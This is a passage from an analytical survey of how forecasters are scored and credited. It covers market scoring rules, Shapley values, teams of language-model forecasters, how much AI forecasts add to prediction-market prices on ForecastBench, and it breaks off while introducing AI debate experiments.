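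A trader who moves only once does best by reporting honestly. The price Ben replaces is already fixed, so he can influence only the log score of his own price, and the log score is proper. If he believes 80%, moving the price from 0.6 to 0.8 gives him an expected payment of 0.092. Stopping at 0.7 would reduce it to 0.066, and going to 0.9 would reduce it to 0.047.

D gained from exaggerating because the average diluted D's report. In the market, Ben's report becomes the aggregate, so he has no dilution to overcome. But the rule requires Ben to do the combining himself, by working out how much of what he knows is already in the price before he moves it.

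### Why the order matters

Ann's and Ben's payments depend on who trades first. Suppose Ann's information multiplies the odds by 1.5 and Ben's multiplies them by 8/3, regardless of who trades first. If Ben trades first, starting from even odds, he moves the price to 8/11, or about 0.727, and Ann then moves it to 0.8. If the event occurs, the payments are as follows.

| Order | Ann | Ben | Total |
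|---|---|---|---|
| Ann first | 0.182 | 0.288 | 0.470 |
| Ben first | 0.095 | 0.375 | 0.470 |
| Average | 0.139 | 0.331 | 0.470 |

Each trader earns more by going first, although the order of trading doesn't change the final price. A trader's average earnings over all possible orders are their Shapley value, where a group's value is the log score of its price minus the log score of the starting price.

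An organizer can pay Shapley values on average without working through every possible order, by drawing one order at random and letting each trader move once. This works as long as each trader combines their information correctly with the price. Honest reporting remains the best choice because each trader still has only one move. However, each trader's earnings depend partly on luck in the draw.

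### When traders hold information back

Most real markets let people choose when to trade. In *Informational Substitutes* (2016), the computer scientists Yiling Chen and Bo Waggoner analysed when rational traders choose to trade under a market scoring rule. They found that everyone reveals what they know as early as possible if the traders' pieces of information are substitutes, and waits as long as possible if the pieces are complements.

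Two small examples show why. In the first, an event has a 50% chance, and Ann and Ben each have a separate test that is right 80% of the time. In the second, Ann and Ben each see one coin toss, and the event occurs only if both coins land heads, so the price starts at 0.25.

| | Expected payment for trading first | Expected payment for trading second |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests of the same event | 0.193 | 0.126 |
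| Two coins that must both land heads | 0.216 | 0.347 |

The tests are substitutes, because Ben's result is worth less once the price reflects Ann's. Each of them wants to trade first, so the price quickly reflects both results. The coins are complements, because Ann's coin alone can't confirm the event, but once the price reflects Ben's coin, hers determines whether the event happened. If Ann can trade both before and after Ben, she earns more by waiting, whether her coin landed heads or tails.

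Ann waits because she is paid exactly her marginal contribution. The delay doesn't hurt the traders here, but it can hurt a group that has to act before the market closes.

Whether two pieces of information are substitutes also depends on how the organizer scores the forecast. Under the log score, signals are substitutes if they are independent once the outcome is known, like the two tests, and complements if they both bear on the outcome but are independent before it is known, like the two coins. Real information often falls between these cases, and then the theory gives no simple prediction about when people will trade.

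### Rewarding correct minorities

Numerai and market scoring rules pay people for information they already have. Payment can also affect which information they look for. In *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence* (2017), Richard Mann and Dirk Helbing modelled a large group in which each member chooses one of many factors to study and votes according to that factor. The majority vote is the group's prediction. Mann and Helbing compared three payment rules: a fixed reward for every correct vote, a fixed prize shared among everyone who votes correctly, and a reward for voting correctly when the majority is wrong.

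When members received a fixed reward for accuracy, they concentrated on the most informative factors, and the group lost the information in the rest. Sharing a prize, as in a betting market, reduced this crowding but did not eliminate it. Rewarding members who were right when most of the group was wrong spread attention most effectively and made the group most accurate.

In a simple example, four factors each point to yes or no with equal probability. The first counts double, and the outcome is whichever side has more weight. The first factor matches the outcome 87.5% of the time, and each of the others matches it 62.5% of the time. If members get a fixed reward for accuracy, they all study the first factor, and the group is also right 87.5% of the time. If 40% of them studied the first factor and 20% studied each of the others, the majority would always be right.

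If Mann and Helbing's minority reward applied while everyone was studying the first factor, nobody would earn anything, because they would all be in the majority when that factor was right and all be wrong when it wasn't. Someone who switched to another factor would collect the reward 12.5% of the time, so people would have a reason to study different factors. Once the majority was always right, the rewards would stop, just as MMC would fall to zero if Numerai's Meta Model were perfect.

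In the model, members vote as their factor suggests, but a minority reward gives them a reason not to. A member who studies the first factor, and expects everyone else to do the same, could vote against it. That vote would be wrong 87.5% of the time, without penalty, and would earn the reward the other 12.5%. The member would be rewarded as often as someone who had studied a neglected factor, without learning anything new.

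Charging for incorrect dissent would help. In this example, any charge above one-seventh of the reward makes it unprofitable to automatically vote against the first factor. Studying a neglected factor is still profitable if the charge is below one-third of the reward, because honest dissent is right more often than automatic dissent. Numerai's burns and the losses in Hanson's market impose a similar cost on people who disagree without good information.

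## Choosing language models for a forecasting team

People change what they report when they are paid for their contribution, but a language model doesn't respond to a payment rule unless its developer trains it on one. An organizer building a team of models can therefore concentrate on which ones to include and how many forecasts to take from each. An early study by Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) left both questions open. They asked 12 language models for probabilities on 31 yes-or-no questions and took the median. Douven (2026) notes in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that the median forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from those of a crowd of 925 people, though 31 questions are too few to reveal any but a large difference.

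### Five forecasts from five models

Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic studied how best to allocate five forecasts per question among five language models. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 tournament for AI forecasters on the forecasting website Metaculus. One question was whether Greenland would announce a date for an independence referendum before July. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 were general-purpose models. The fifth was gpt-oss-120b, an open model that Mantic had trained further on about 10,000 forecasting questions. According to Mantic's earlier account, *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), this training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's.

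The score is a log score, rescaled so that a forecast of 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100. Each model made three forecasts per question, so a team could include at most three from any one model. That leaves 101 possible teams, and Aitchison and colleagues scored each team's average forecast. They calculated each model's replaceability, which is the best team's score minus the score of the best team that excludes that model.

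| Model | Forecasts in the best team | Replaceability |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1 | about 1.7 |
| Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | 2 | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | under 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | under 0.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 0 by definition |

Grok 4 ranked third when scored alone but was the hardest to replace. The difference is small in absolute terms. An extra 1.7 points on a score of about 46 is equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome from 68.7% to 69.5%.

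The five models scored within a few points of each other alone, so they differed mainly in how far apart their forecasts were. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave probabilities close to Gemini 3 Pro's, while Grok 4 and the fine-tuned model gave probabilities further from it. When two forecasters are equally accurate, a larger typical gap between their forecasts means their errors are less correlated. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, whereas adding the fine-tuned model gained about 2.7.

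### Replaceability and leave-one-out contribution

A model's leave-one-out contribution is how much the team's performance changes when the model is removed. Replaceability measures the change after the organizer fills the empty place with the best available substitute. Suppose a team has room for two forecasts, and three models are available. A and A′ have an error correlation of 0.9, B's errors are uncorrelated with theirs, and each model has an error variance of 1. The best team is B with either A or A′, and the average of their forecasts has an error variance of 0.5.

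| Model in the team | Variance if it leaves | Leave-one-out contribution | Variance after the best substitution | Replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

An organizer deciding which subscriptions to keep should look at replaceability, since the money saved on one model can pay for another. Leave-one-out is more relevant if a model might fail when there is no time to find a substitute. Neither measure justifies dropping two models at once. For example, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro may each be easy to replace only because the other is available.

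Aitchison and colleagues used the same 113 questions to choose the best team and to score it, and they give no confidence intervals. They consider the ranking robust and the exact values only indicative. The ranking may be less robust than they believe. Replaceability can't be negative, so a model that joins the best team by luck will still get a positive score.

A rough calculation puts the standard error over 113 questions between about 0.6 and 1.4 points, so Grok 4's advantage could be real, but the fine-tuned model's 0.6 points would be hard to distinguish from zero. The calculation is based on swapping one forecast in five for another that is 15 percentage points away, which moves the average by 3 percentage points. Raising a 70% average to 73% adds about 6 points to the score if the event happens and subtracts about 15 if it doesn't.

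The calculation also represents each model by the average of its three forecasts, even in teams meant to include only one of them. It therefore shows how to weight the models, but not how five single forecasts would perform. The combined forecast of a real team of five would be somewhat noisier.

### How similar are language models' errors?

Grok 4 was valuable because the other models resembled each other, and most other studies also find strong similarities between models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 Metaculus questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for people. All three also overestimated the chance of "yes" by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, a shared bias that averaging their forecasts cannot remove.

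The figure of 0.77 is weaker evidence of shared reasoning than it looks. Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two forecasters guess independently at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If half the events happen, their errors still have a correlation of 0.86, because both forecasts are too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't. This correlation limits how much averaging can help, but it would arise even if the models were not similar. The comparison with people is fair only if the earlier research measured people's errors in the same way.

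Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because two models can choose different wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with about 13% at random. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

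More accurate models seem to make more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues found this even after accounting for shared developer, shared architecture and similar size, and they report that Goel and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Some of this similarity could come from errors in the answer keys, since good models would agree on the right answer and be marked wrong together. The studies also compare models of different ability and don't track forecasting errors from one model generation to the next. Grok 4 and Mantic's fine-tuned model show that a model can be accurate without closely matching the others.

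Repeated forecasts from one model add little. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Averaging 30 answers from the same model typically reduced its error by only about 2%. Unbiased, independent answers would have reduced it by 57% to 85%, depending on the model and the data set. Averaging removed the random variation between answers but not the model's typical error on each question. Answers from different models had an error correlation of 0.59. At that correlation, 30 answers from different models are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones.

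The models' football forecasts were also similar to one another. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), averaging seven models' forecasts for 104 matches gave a Brier score only 0.0047 better than the average of their individual scores, which was above 0.5. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, that improvement equals the diversity of the models' forecasts.

### How many bots to include

Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament tested much larger teams. It had 297 scored questions and 173 bots, which are automated forecasters built around language models. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions. *FutureEval Spring Results* (Metaculus, 2026) ranked the bots on the other questions, formed teams from the top of the ranking down, and compared each team with the professionals.

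The top bot alone scored −4.51, where zero means as accurate as the professionals. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. A team of four did best, but the differences among these small teams are well within the noise. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten bots, then levelled off at around 50 bots. In Metaculus's main comparison, the ten-bot team scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37.

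Metaculus attributes the decline to the lower skill of the bots that joined later. Similarity among the bots probably also limited the gains. In a survey of bot makers, all ten of the highest-placed respondents outside Metaculus used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model for their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. The winning bot already combined several runs, so its forecasts had some of the benefit of averaging before it joined a team.

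These results come from adding bots to a team in order of accuracy. A team chosen for complementary errors might keep improving up to a larger size, and Metaculus suggests testing this. The 11th-place bot, the highest-ranked with public code, already included Grok because its forecasts had a low correlation with the other models'.

### When the best model beats the team

In some studies, most teams do worse than their best member. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked models and people to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The models compared every pair of projects while fundraising was under way, and the researchers turned these judgments into rankings. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual results. Combining it with the best human's ranking, which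 had a correlation of 0.45, lowered the correlation to 0.67. Teams made up of the top three models, all 20 models, or all the models and people together also scored below 0.74.

The exception was a pair of nearly equal models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini. They scored 0.71 alone and 0.77 together, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

The comparison also favours the best model, because nobody knew in advance which one it would be. In a second test with 26 projects, the models' ranking correlated at only 0.54 with their ranking in the first. An organizer who had to choose one model beforehand could not count on getting 0.74.

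*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports the same pattern in majority votes on questions with checkable answers. Across all 455 trios of 15 models, the vote was less accurate than the trio's best member by an average of 10 percentage points on a hard test and 2 on an easier set. The weaker models often outvoted the stronger one. In the Colombian law study, a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

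Chen also cites Li and colleagues, who found that repeated answers from one strong model often beat a mixture of models. They explain this as a trade-off between quality and diversity, in which mixing helps only if the models are similarly good. Chen tested that condition with six models whose accuracy ranged from 74% to 87%. Three answers from different models beat three answers from the best one by 2.7 percentage points on average. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for the different models and 0.80 for repeated answers from the best model. On a mathematics test where the different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, the advantage was 2 points and not statistically significant.

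The formula for averaging two unbiased advisors' forecasts shows how these findings are related. The table gives how far a second model's squared error can exceed the best model's before a plain average of the two stops being worthwhile. The last column assumes that two forecasts from the best model have an error correlation of 0.9.

| Error correlation between the two models | To beat one forecast from the best model | To beat two forecasts from the best model |
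|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 55% |
| 0.7 | 36% | 24% |
| 0.8 | 23% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 0% |

A team is likely to beat its best model when its members are about equally accurate and make different mistakes, as in Mantic's data. The best model, or repeated forecasts from it, should do better than the team when it is clearly more accurate and the others share its errors. When the models are about equally accurate and make very similar mistakes, the choice hardly matters. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the average of four models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.219 and the median 0.215, compared with 0.217 for the best model.

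Weighting forecasts better can make weaker models useful. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,121 pairs of models on ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters. The researchers divided the models into 16 overlapping groups and left the best model in each group out of the pairs. Only 6% of the pairs matched or beat their group's best model with a plain average, but 28% did with weights learned from half of the data and tested on the other half.

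At least one weighted pair succeeded in 11 of the 16 groups. But Peng and colleagues identified the successful pairs from their test scores, so an organizer choosing a pair in advance would succeed less often. Adding a third model raised the number of groups to 12, but with four or five models it was 11 again.

Douven's study trained a method for weighting the forecasts of 15 models on 160 questions and tested it on 94 that were resolved after all the models' training data ended. The size of a model's weight had a correlation of 0.48 with how independent its errors were and −0.08 with its accuracy rank. This fits the case for choosing models by contribution, but with only 15 models, the first correlation could be due to chance. The forecasts were also poor. The plain average had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, and the weighted forecast scored 0.241.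 Much of the improvement may have come from making bad forecasts less confident.

### Shapley credit for AI agents

In some teams, each language model is an agent that does part of a larger task, such as finding information or checking an answer. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes using Shapley values to divide the team's reward, so that each agent's share is its Shapley value divided by the total reward. A negative value means the agent makes the team worse.

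These values don't predict what happens when an agent leaves. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team of three agents that give the same perfect answer. Any one of them alone would earn the team 14 points. The table compares this team with two others that also earn 14.

| Team | Shapley value of each agent | Loss if one agent leaves |
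|---|---|---|
| Three agents with the same answer | 4.67 | 0 |
| Three agents with separate, equally valuable tasks | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Three agents in a chain that fails without any one of them | 4.67 | 14 |

An agent's Shapley value equals the performance the team would lose by removing that agent only when the agents' contributions are additive. An organizer who wants to cut costs therefore has to test the team's performance without each agent being considered for removal.

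*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* also states that duplicating another agent's work earns almost no credit. That is true of leave-one-out contributions but not of Shapley values, which split the credit equally among duplicates. Someone who owned one of the three identical agents could gain points by adding two more copies. Five agents would then share the 14 points, and the owner's three would receive a total of 8.4, compared with 4.67 for the original one.

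Dividing credit widely can make it less useful for training. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) compared approximate Shapley values with a leave-one-out score for assigning a team's reward to its agents. With Shapley values, the team was less likely to rank the right answer first or in its top three, but about as likely to include it in its top ten. The researchers suggest that Shapley values spread credit too thinly to identify the decisive steps, and that estimating them from a limited number of orderings of the agents added noise.

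Testing the effect of removing an agent is harder when agents read each other's work. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that deleting an agent changes what later agents receive, so the loss includes their reaction to the missing message. To learn how the team would work without the agent, an organizer has to run the whole task again. If the models forecast separately, as in Mantic's study, the organizer can test any smaller team by recalculating the average from saved forecasts.

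## What AI forecasters add to a market price

On many public questions, the price of a prediction market already provides a good aggregate forecast that anyone can read for free, whereas a team of language models has to produce its own. Here the market is the group, and its price p, read as a probability, is the aggregate. An AI system that forecasts a probability f contributes if a combination of f and p is more accurate than p alone. The outcome y is coded as 1 or 0, as in the Brier score.

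### Edge over the market

One apparent way to allow for the free price is to subtract each forecaster's Brier score from the market's. The difference is the forecaster's edge over the market:

average edge = average of (p − y)² − average of (f − y)²

If all the forecasters answer the same questions, the first average is the same for each of them, so a lower Brier score means a higher edge. The edge shows which forecasters beat the market, but it ranks them exactly as the Brier score does.

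In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), Vaticinus Research, which builds forecasting systems, checked this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found the two rankings identical in every round. In the July 2024 round, the market price had a Brier score of 0.069, better than all 130 language model versions tested. Of the 15 versions with the highest edge, 14 had the price in their prompts, including the top one, a version of GPT-4o.

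The rankings can differ when forecasters answer different questions, but only because some of them chose questions on which the market did badly.

### When a blend beats the price

To measure contribution, suppose the group moves the price a fraction w of the way towards the AI's forecast. The blend is p + w(f − p), and its squared error is

(y − p)² − 2w(y − p)(f − p) + w²(f − p)²

Let A be the average of (y − p)(f − p) over many questions, and D the average of (f − p)². The blend improves on the market's Brier score by

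2wA − w²D

When w is small, the second term is negligible, so a small weight on the AI helps only if A is positive, meaning that the outcome tends to be on the AI's side of the price. For a forecaster that copies the price, f − p is always zero, and so is A. The best weight is A/D, which improves the Brier score by A²/D.

Suppose the market prices 20 events at 50%, and ten of them happen. A guesser says 60% or 40% and is on the right side half the time. An informed but overconfident forecaster says 80% or 20% and is on the right side 60% of the time.

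| Forecaster | Brier score | Edge | A | Best weight | Brier score of best blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | any | 0.25 |
| Guesser | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Informed but overconfident | 0.28 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 1/3 | 0.24 |

Only the forecaster with the worst edge contributes anything. Giving it a weight of one-third turns its 80% and 20% forecasts into 60% and 40%, which matches how often it is right.

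The edge equals the improvement from replacing the price entirely (w = 1), which is 2A − D. A forecaster that beats the market must therefore have a positive A. But a forecaster can also lose to the market by any amount less than D and still improve a blend.

### The encompassing regression

An organizer has to estimate the weights from past questions. One method considers only weights that are not negative and add up to 1, and picks the pair with the lowest Brier score. Another is the encompassing regression, which uses log odds, L(q) = ln(q/(1 − q)):

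log odds of the event = a + b·L(p) + c·L(f)

If c is zero, the price "encompasses" the forecast, meaning that the forecast adds no information to the price. When f and p are very similar, though, shifting weight from one to the other barely changes the regression's predictions, so the estimate of c is unreliable.

The gain in log-likelihood avoids this problem. It measures how much the average log score improves when f is added to a regression that uses only p. The gain is in nats because the score uses natural logarithms. A forecaster that only makes the price more or less extreme gains nothing, because the price-only regression can already do that.

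In the example, the price-only regression always predicts 50%. Adding the informed forecaster lets it predict 60% or 40%, which raises the average log score from −0.693 to −0.673, a gain of 0.020 nats. However, adding even random numbers to a regression improves its score on the questions used to fit it. With N questions, the average gain from luck is about 1/(2N), or 0.025 nats for 20 questions. This is larger than the informed forecaster's gain, so 20 questions are too few to detect it. With 2,000 questions, the average gain from luck would be only 0.00025 nats.

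### ForecastBench and the parity finding

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Half the questions in each round are dataset questions, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The other half are market questions, taken from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Some of these sites publish a crowd forecast instead of a traded price, but ForecastBench treats both the same way.

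The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) still ranked superforecasters ahead of every model. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also became the first to rank above them on market questions. The institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

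The human forecasts all date from July 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little, whereas they usually discuss and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), written in November after Alexander talked to people at the institute, still cites the July post. More recent evidence comes from Metaculus's summer tournament, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the top ten bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (Wilson, 2026,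 *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

On market questions, ForecastBench's tournament score is based on the forecaster's edge over the market. It subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, then adds the market's average Brier score over all questions. The published index is 100 × (1 − the square root of the result), so always answering 50% would score about 50 and perfect foresight about 100.

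*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis, estimates that a forecaster who simply submitted the market price shown by ForecastBench would score 70.9 on the August 2026 scale. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, but 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher than 70.9. ForecastBench also runs its own models with and without the price in the prompt. Their median score was 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, so the median model would have scored higher by submitting the price unchanged.

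The constant changes as more questions resolve, so scores from different dates are not comparable. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters' market score as 80.3 in April 2026. By August it was 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed.

### Blending AI forecasts with prices

The clearest evidence that an AI system can improve a market price comes from *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025). Their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, uses ten AI agents that search the news and make separate forecasts. A supervising agent looks into their disagreements, and a final step moves the combined forecast away from 50%. They tested the system on 322 heavily traded markets about politics, economics and technology, forecasting each at five dates. ForecastGym, which tested four models on 144 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi,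 found no such benefit from blending AI forecasts with market prices.

| Questions | AI alone | Price alone | Weight on AI | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster, heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.33 | 0.106 |
| AIA Forecaster, 76 ForecastBench market questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.87 | 0.079 |
| ForecastGym, average of four models | 0.219 | 0.176 | 0.20 | 0.179 |
| ForecastGym, average of four models | 0.219 | 0.176 | 0.50 | 0.189 |

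On the heavily traded markets, the AIA Forecaster was less accurate than the price, but blending the two was more accurate than the price alone, as with the overconfident forecaster in the example. The AI's best weight in the blend was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.47. Under the formula for a blend, that weight and an edge of −0.015 imply that the AI's forecasts were typically about 21 percentage points from the price and that blending should lower the Brier score by about 0.005, as it did.

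The 76 ForecastBench questions seem to show the opposite, with the AI beating the price and the price adding nothing. But Alur and colleagues report that the system scored 0.085 on these questions without seeing the price and 0.075 after seeing it. So the forecasts in the table were probably made after the system saw the price, in which case it had already combined the price with its own judgment.

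The main doubt about the result on heavily traded markets is that the researchers ran the system after the events were over. They restricted its searches by date, but a search engine can still return a page updated later, and a leaked outcome would look like information missing from the price. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained leaks. In a check on ForecastBench questions, allowing for these leaks changed the Brier score by less than 0.001.

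*ForecastGym* repeated its searches after the events. Even with the date filters of the three search services it used, the results all but revealed the outcome for 43% to 92% of questions, depending on the service. Alur and colleagues ran a live test, where such leaks are impossible. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but only 64 markets had closed, too few to tell the two apart.

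ForecastGym avoids leaks by saving search results while the questions are still open. It also hides the price from the models. A, calculated from the scores of its two blends, was about −0.005 for the last forecasts before each event and about zero over all forecasts. When these models disagreed with the market, the outcome was no more likely to favor their side than the price implied. With only 144 questions, a small positive A remains possible.

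The four models mostly lacked information that traders had. For one album, every search service returned first-week sales projections of at most 46,000, while the market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000. The models could also be ahead of the market. In another question, a product's early review scores came out above the threshold, and the models raised their forecasts sharply while the market price stayed below 50%.

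The two studies' results may differ because they tested different systems. The AIA Forecaster runs its own searches and combines ten forecasts, while ForecastGym gave each model the same saved results from one search service. The questions also differed. More than half of ForecastGym's forecasts were about standard sports bets, on which the models were nearly as accurate as the market.

An AI system with information missing from the price should be able to make money by trading. ForecastGym simulated buying whichever side a model favoured when the model's forecast differed from the price by more than five percentage points. Selling at the next collection of evidence, usually two days later, lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar after trading costs. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports much better results, including a founder's claim that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million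 on Kalshi in seven months. Such stories are weak evidence, because people whose systems lost money have less reason to tell anyone.

### How much standard models add

Vaticinus measured the gain in log-likelihood for the models that ForecastBench runs itself, using about 371,000 forecasts from July 2024 to May 2026. The models made these forecasts before the outcomes were known, so the outcomes could not have leaked into them. The average gain was 0.0046 nats before subtracting the effect of luck and 0.0012 after. If a forecast typically gives 70% to what happens, a gain of 0.0012 nats raises that to 70.1%. Newer models did not add more than older ones.

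Superforecasters added far more, 0.091 nats, which is enough to raise a probability of 70% to about 77%. This estimate is based on 23 people in the July 2024 round, who answered only about 28 market questions each. Vaticinus subtracted 1/(2N) for them too, but that correction is only approximate in such small samples and may not remove all of the luck. On the 56 questions that both groups answered, superforecasters added 0.087 nats more than the models, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.177, so their advantage is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

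How much a forecaster appears to add also depends on which day's market price it is compared with. On almost the same questions, Vaticinus reports a Brier score of 0.131 for the market and Dominus reports 0.100. ForecastBench shows forecasters a price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A forecaster measured against that older price gets credit for ten days of news that the market price reflects by the due date.

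Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a similar human advantage, with Brier scores of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the market. The company ran the comparison itself, and it covers only 16 races, all held on the same day. It also assumes a Democratic win in Alaska, where the result was still unknown.

Systems that outside teams entered in ForecastBench, many of which search the web, added 0.0040 nats on average. That fits the idea that research adds more than a better model does, but almost all of the gain disappears without their best round.

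### Parity with superforecasters, but not a clear win over the market

Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due. That price is more accurate than the one forecasters saw. After a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%, 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was significantly more accurate. Because this test measures edge, some of the 442 could still improve a blend.

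Two entries came closest to beating the price:

| Entry | Lead over the market's Brier score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi | 0.022 | 0.006 to 0.040 |
| Superforecaster median | 0.017 | 0.002 to 0.035 |

Each interval excludes zero, but with 527 tests, a few entries would probably pass by luck. Dominus argues that these two deserve more trust because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That argument is good for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human reference from the start, but weaker for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute named because it already ranked highly on many of the same questions.

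These results are compatible with parity, because the institute compared AI systems with superforecasters, not with the market. Cassi and the superforecasters have similar leads over the market price, and both leads are uncertain. The parity finding also includes dataset questions, which have no market price, and it concerns the best few systems. Vaticinus's figure of 0.0012 nats is an average over hundreds of versions of standard models, so it is weak evidence about Cassi. If Cassi's lead is real, its A must be positive, and blending its forecasts with the price would be more accurate than using the price alone.

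Even if Cassi and the superforecasters are equally accurate, whichever forecasts differ more from the market price will usually contribute more when blended with it.

### Copying the price

Good Judgment cites the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. It also describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. According to its explanations, the system relied heavily on market-based indicators.

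Vaticinus compared 46 pairs of ForecastBench runs that differed only in whether the prompt included the market price. With the price, the models' forecasts moved closer to it and their Brier scores typically improved by 0.033, but their gain in log-likelihood stayed close to zero. The coefficient c in the encompassing regression also fell. Vaticinus attributes the fall to the growing similarity between f and p rather than to the models no longer using information of their own, since they had added almost nothing even without the price.

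Models don't always copy a market price they are given. When ForecastGym gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the price, the gap between the model's forecasts and the price shrank by about half. The model's Brier score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the market's.

A system whose forecast is close to the market price may have copied the price or reached the same probability through its own research. Either way, the forecast doesn't help someone who already has the price. The difference matters on questions that have no market, where only a system that does its own research can help. Evaluators who want to know how a system will do on such questions should hide the price from it.

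### How reliably contribution ranks forecasters

To test whether each measure gives a stable ranking, Vaticinus split the questions in a round into random halves and ranked the models on each half. The correlation between the two rankings is the measure's split-half reliability.

| Ranking by | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.87 |
| Coefficient c in the encompassing regression | 0.22 |
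| Gain in log-likelihood | 0.09 |

A model's contribution on one half of the questions therefore barely predicts its rank on the other half. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, which relates a test's reliability to its length, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 40 times as many questions as half a round, or roughly 5,000 if half a round has 125. This estimate is very rough, because a small change in a reliability as low as 0.09 would change it a lot.

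The contribution rankings are unreliable partly because the models' true contributions hardly differ. If all of them add almost nothing, luck decides the order. Rankings should be more stable in a group whose members differ more. In the Good Judgment Project, records of 25 to 40 questions were enough to choose forecasters who improved the crowd's forecast, although the crowd's simple average was probably easier to improve than a market price.

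Vaticinus therefore reports contributions only for groups of forecasters, where pooling thousands of forecasts averages out much of the noise. Pooling reduces noise less than it would if the forecasts were independent, because an unexpected outcome affects the scores of all the models that answered that question.

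## AI debaters and the accuracy of the judge

The AI forecasters in the previous sections supplied probabilities that a formula could combine, but AI systems can also supply arguments, which someone has to weigh. Researchers use "debate" for two arrangements. In one, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, who may be a person or another AI model. In the other, several AI systems answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. In both, the natural measure is how much more accurate the final verdict is than it would have been without the debaters or the discussion.

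### Removing one debater

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate before a judge in 2018, as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Experiments on it usually compare three conditions:

- Judge alone: the judge answers without help.
- Consultancy: one AI argues for an answer that the experimenters assign to it, which is correct half the time.
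- Debate: two AIs argue for opposite answers.

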